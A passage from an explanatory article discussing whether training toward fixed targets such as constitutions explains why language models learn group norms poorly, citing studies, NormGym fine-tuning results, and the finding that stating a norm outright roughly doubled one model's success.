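The complaint is less accurate for written standards such as a constitution, which is neither one person's preferences nor an average of many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out that people who compare a model's answers may also be applying a shared standard instead of their own taste. Before any of this training begins, a model has already learned from a great deal of text about groups, including arguments about who behaved badly and why. Wynn and colleagues also make a narrower point, that these methods train toward a target fixed in advance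 while norms change from group to group and from month to month. This applies to a constitution too, unless it includes an instruction to follow local customs and the model can find out what they are.

Neither study shows that the training methods cause the failure, which would require comparing otherwise identical models with and without the training. NormGym's fine-tuning results also cast doubt on that explanation, because the training used evidence about a whole group, including sanctions on other agents, and the model still learned little from others. Changing the target may not be enough if the model can't yet work out which behaviour a sanction was for.

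When people can state a norm, a simpler remedy is to tell the model. Doing so roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success, so a nurse will probably achieve more by explaining the snack queue to a robot than by letting it watch for a month. She can't explain implicit norms, such as how close to stand to the person in front, so the robot has to rely on how other people behave and react. These models used that kind of evidence least well.
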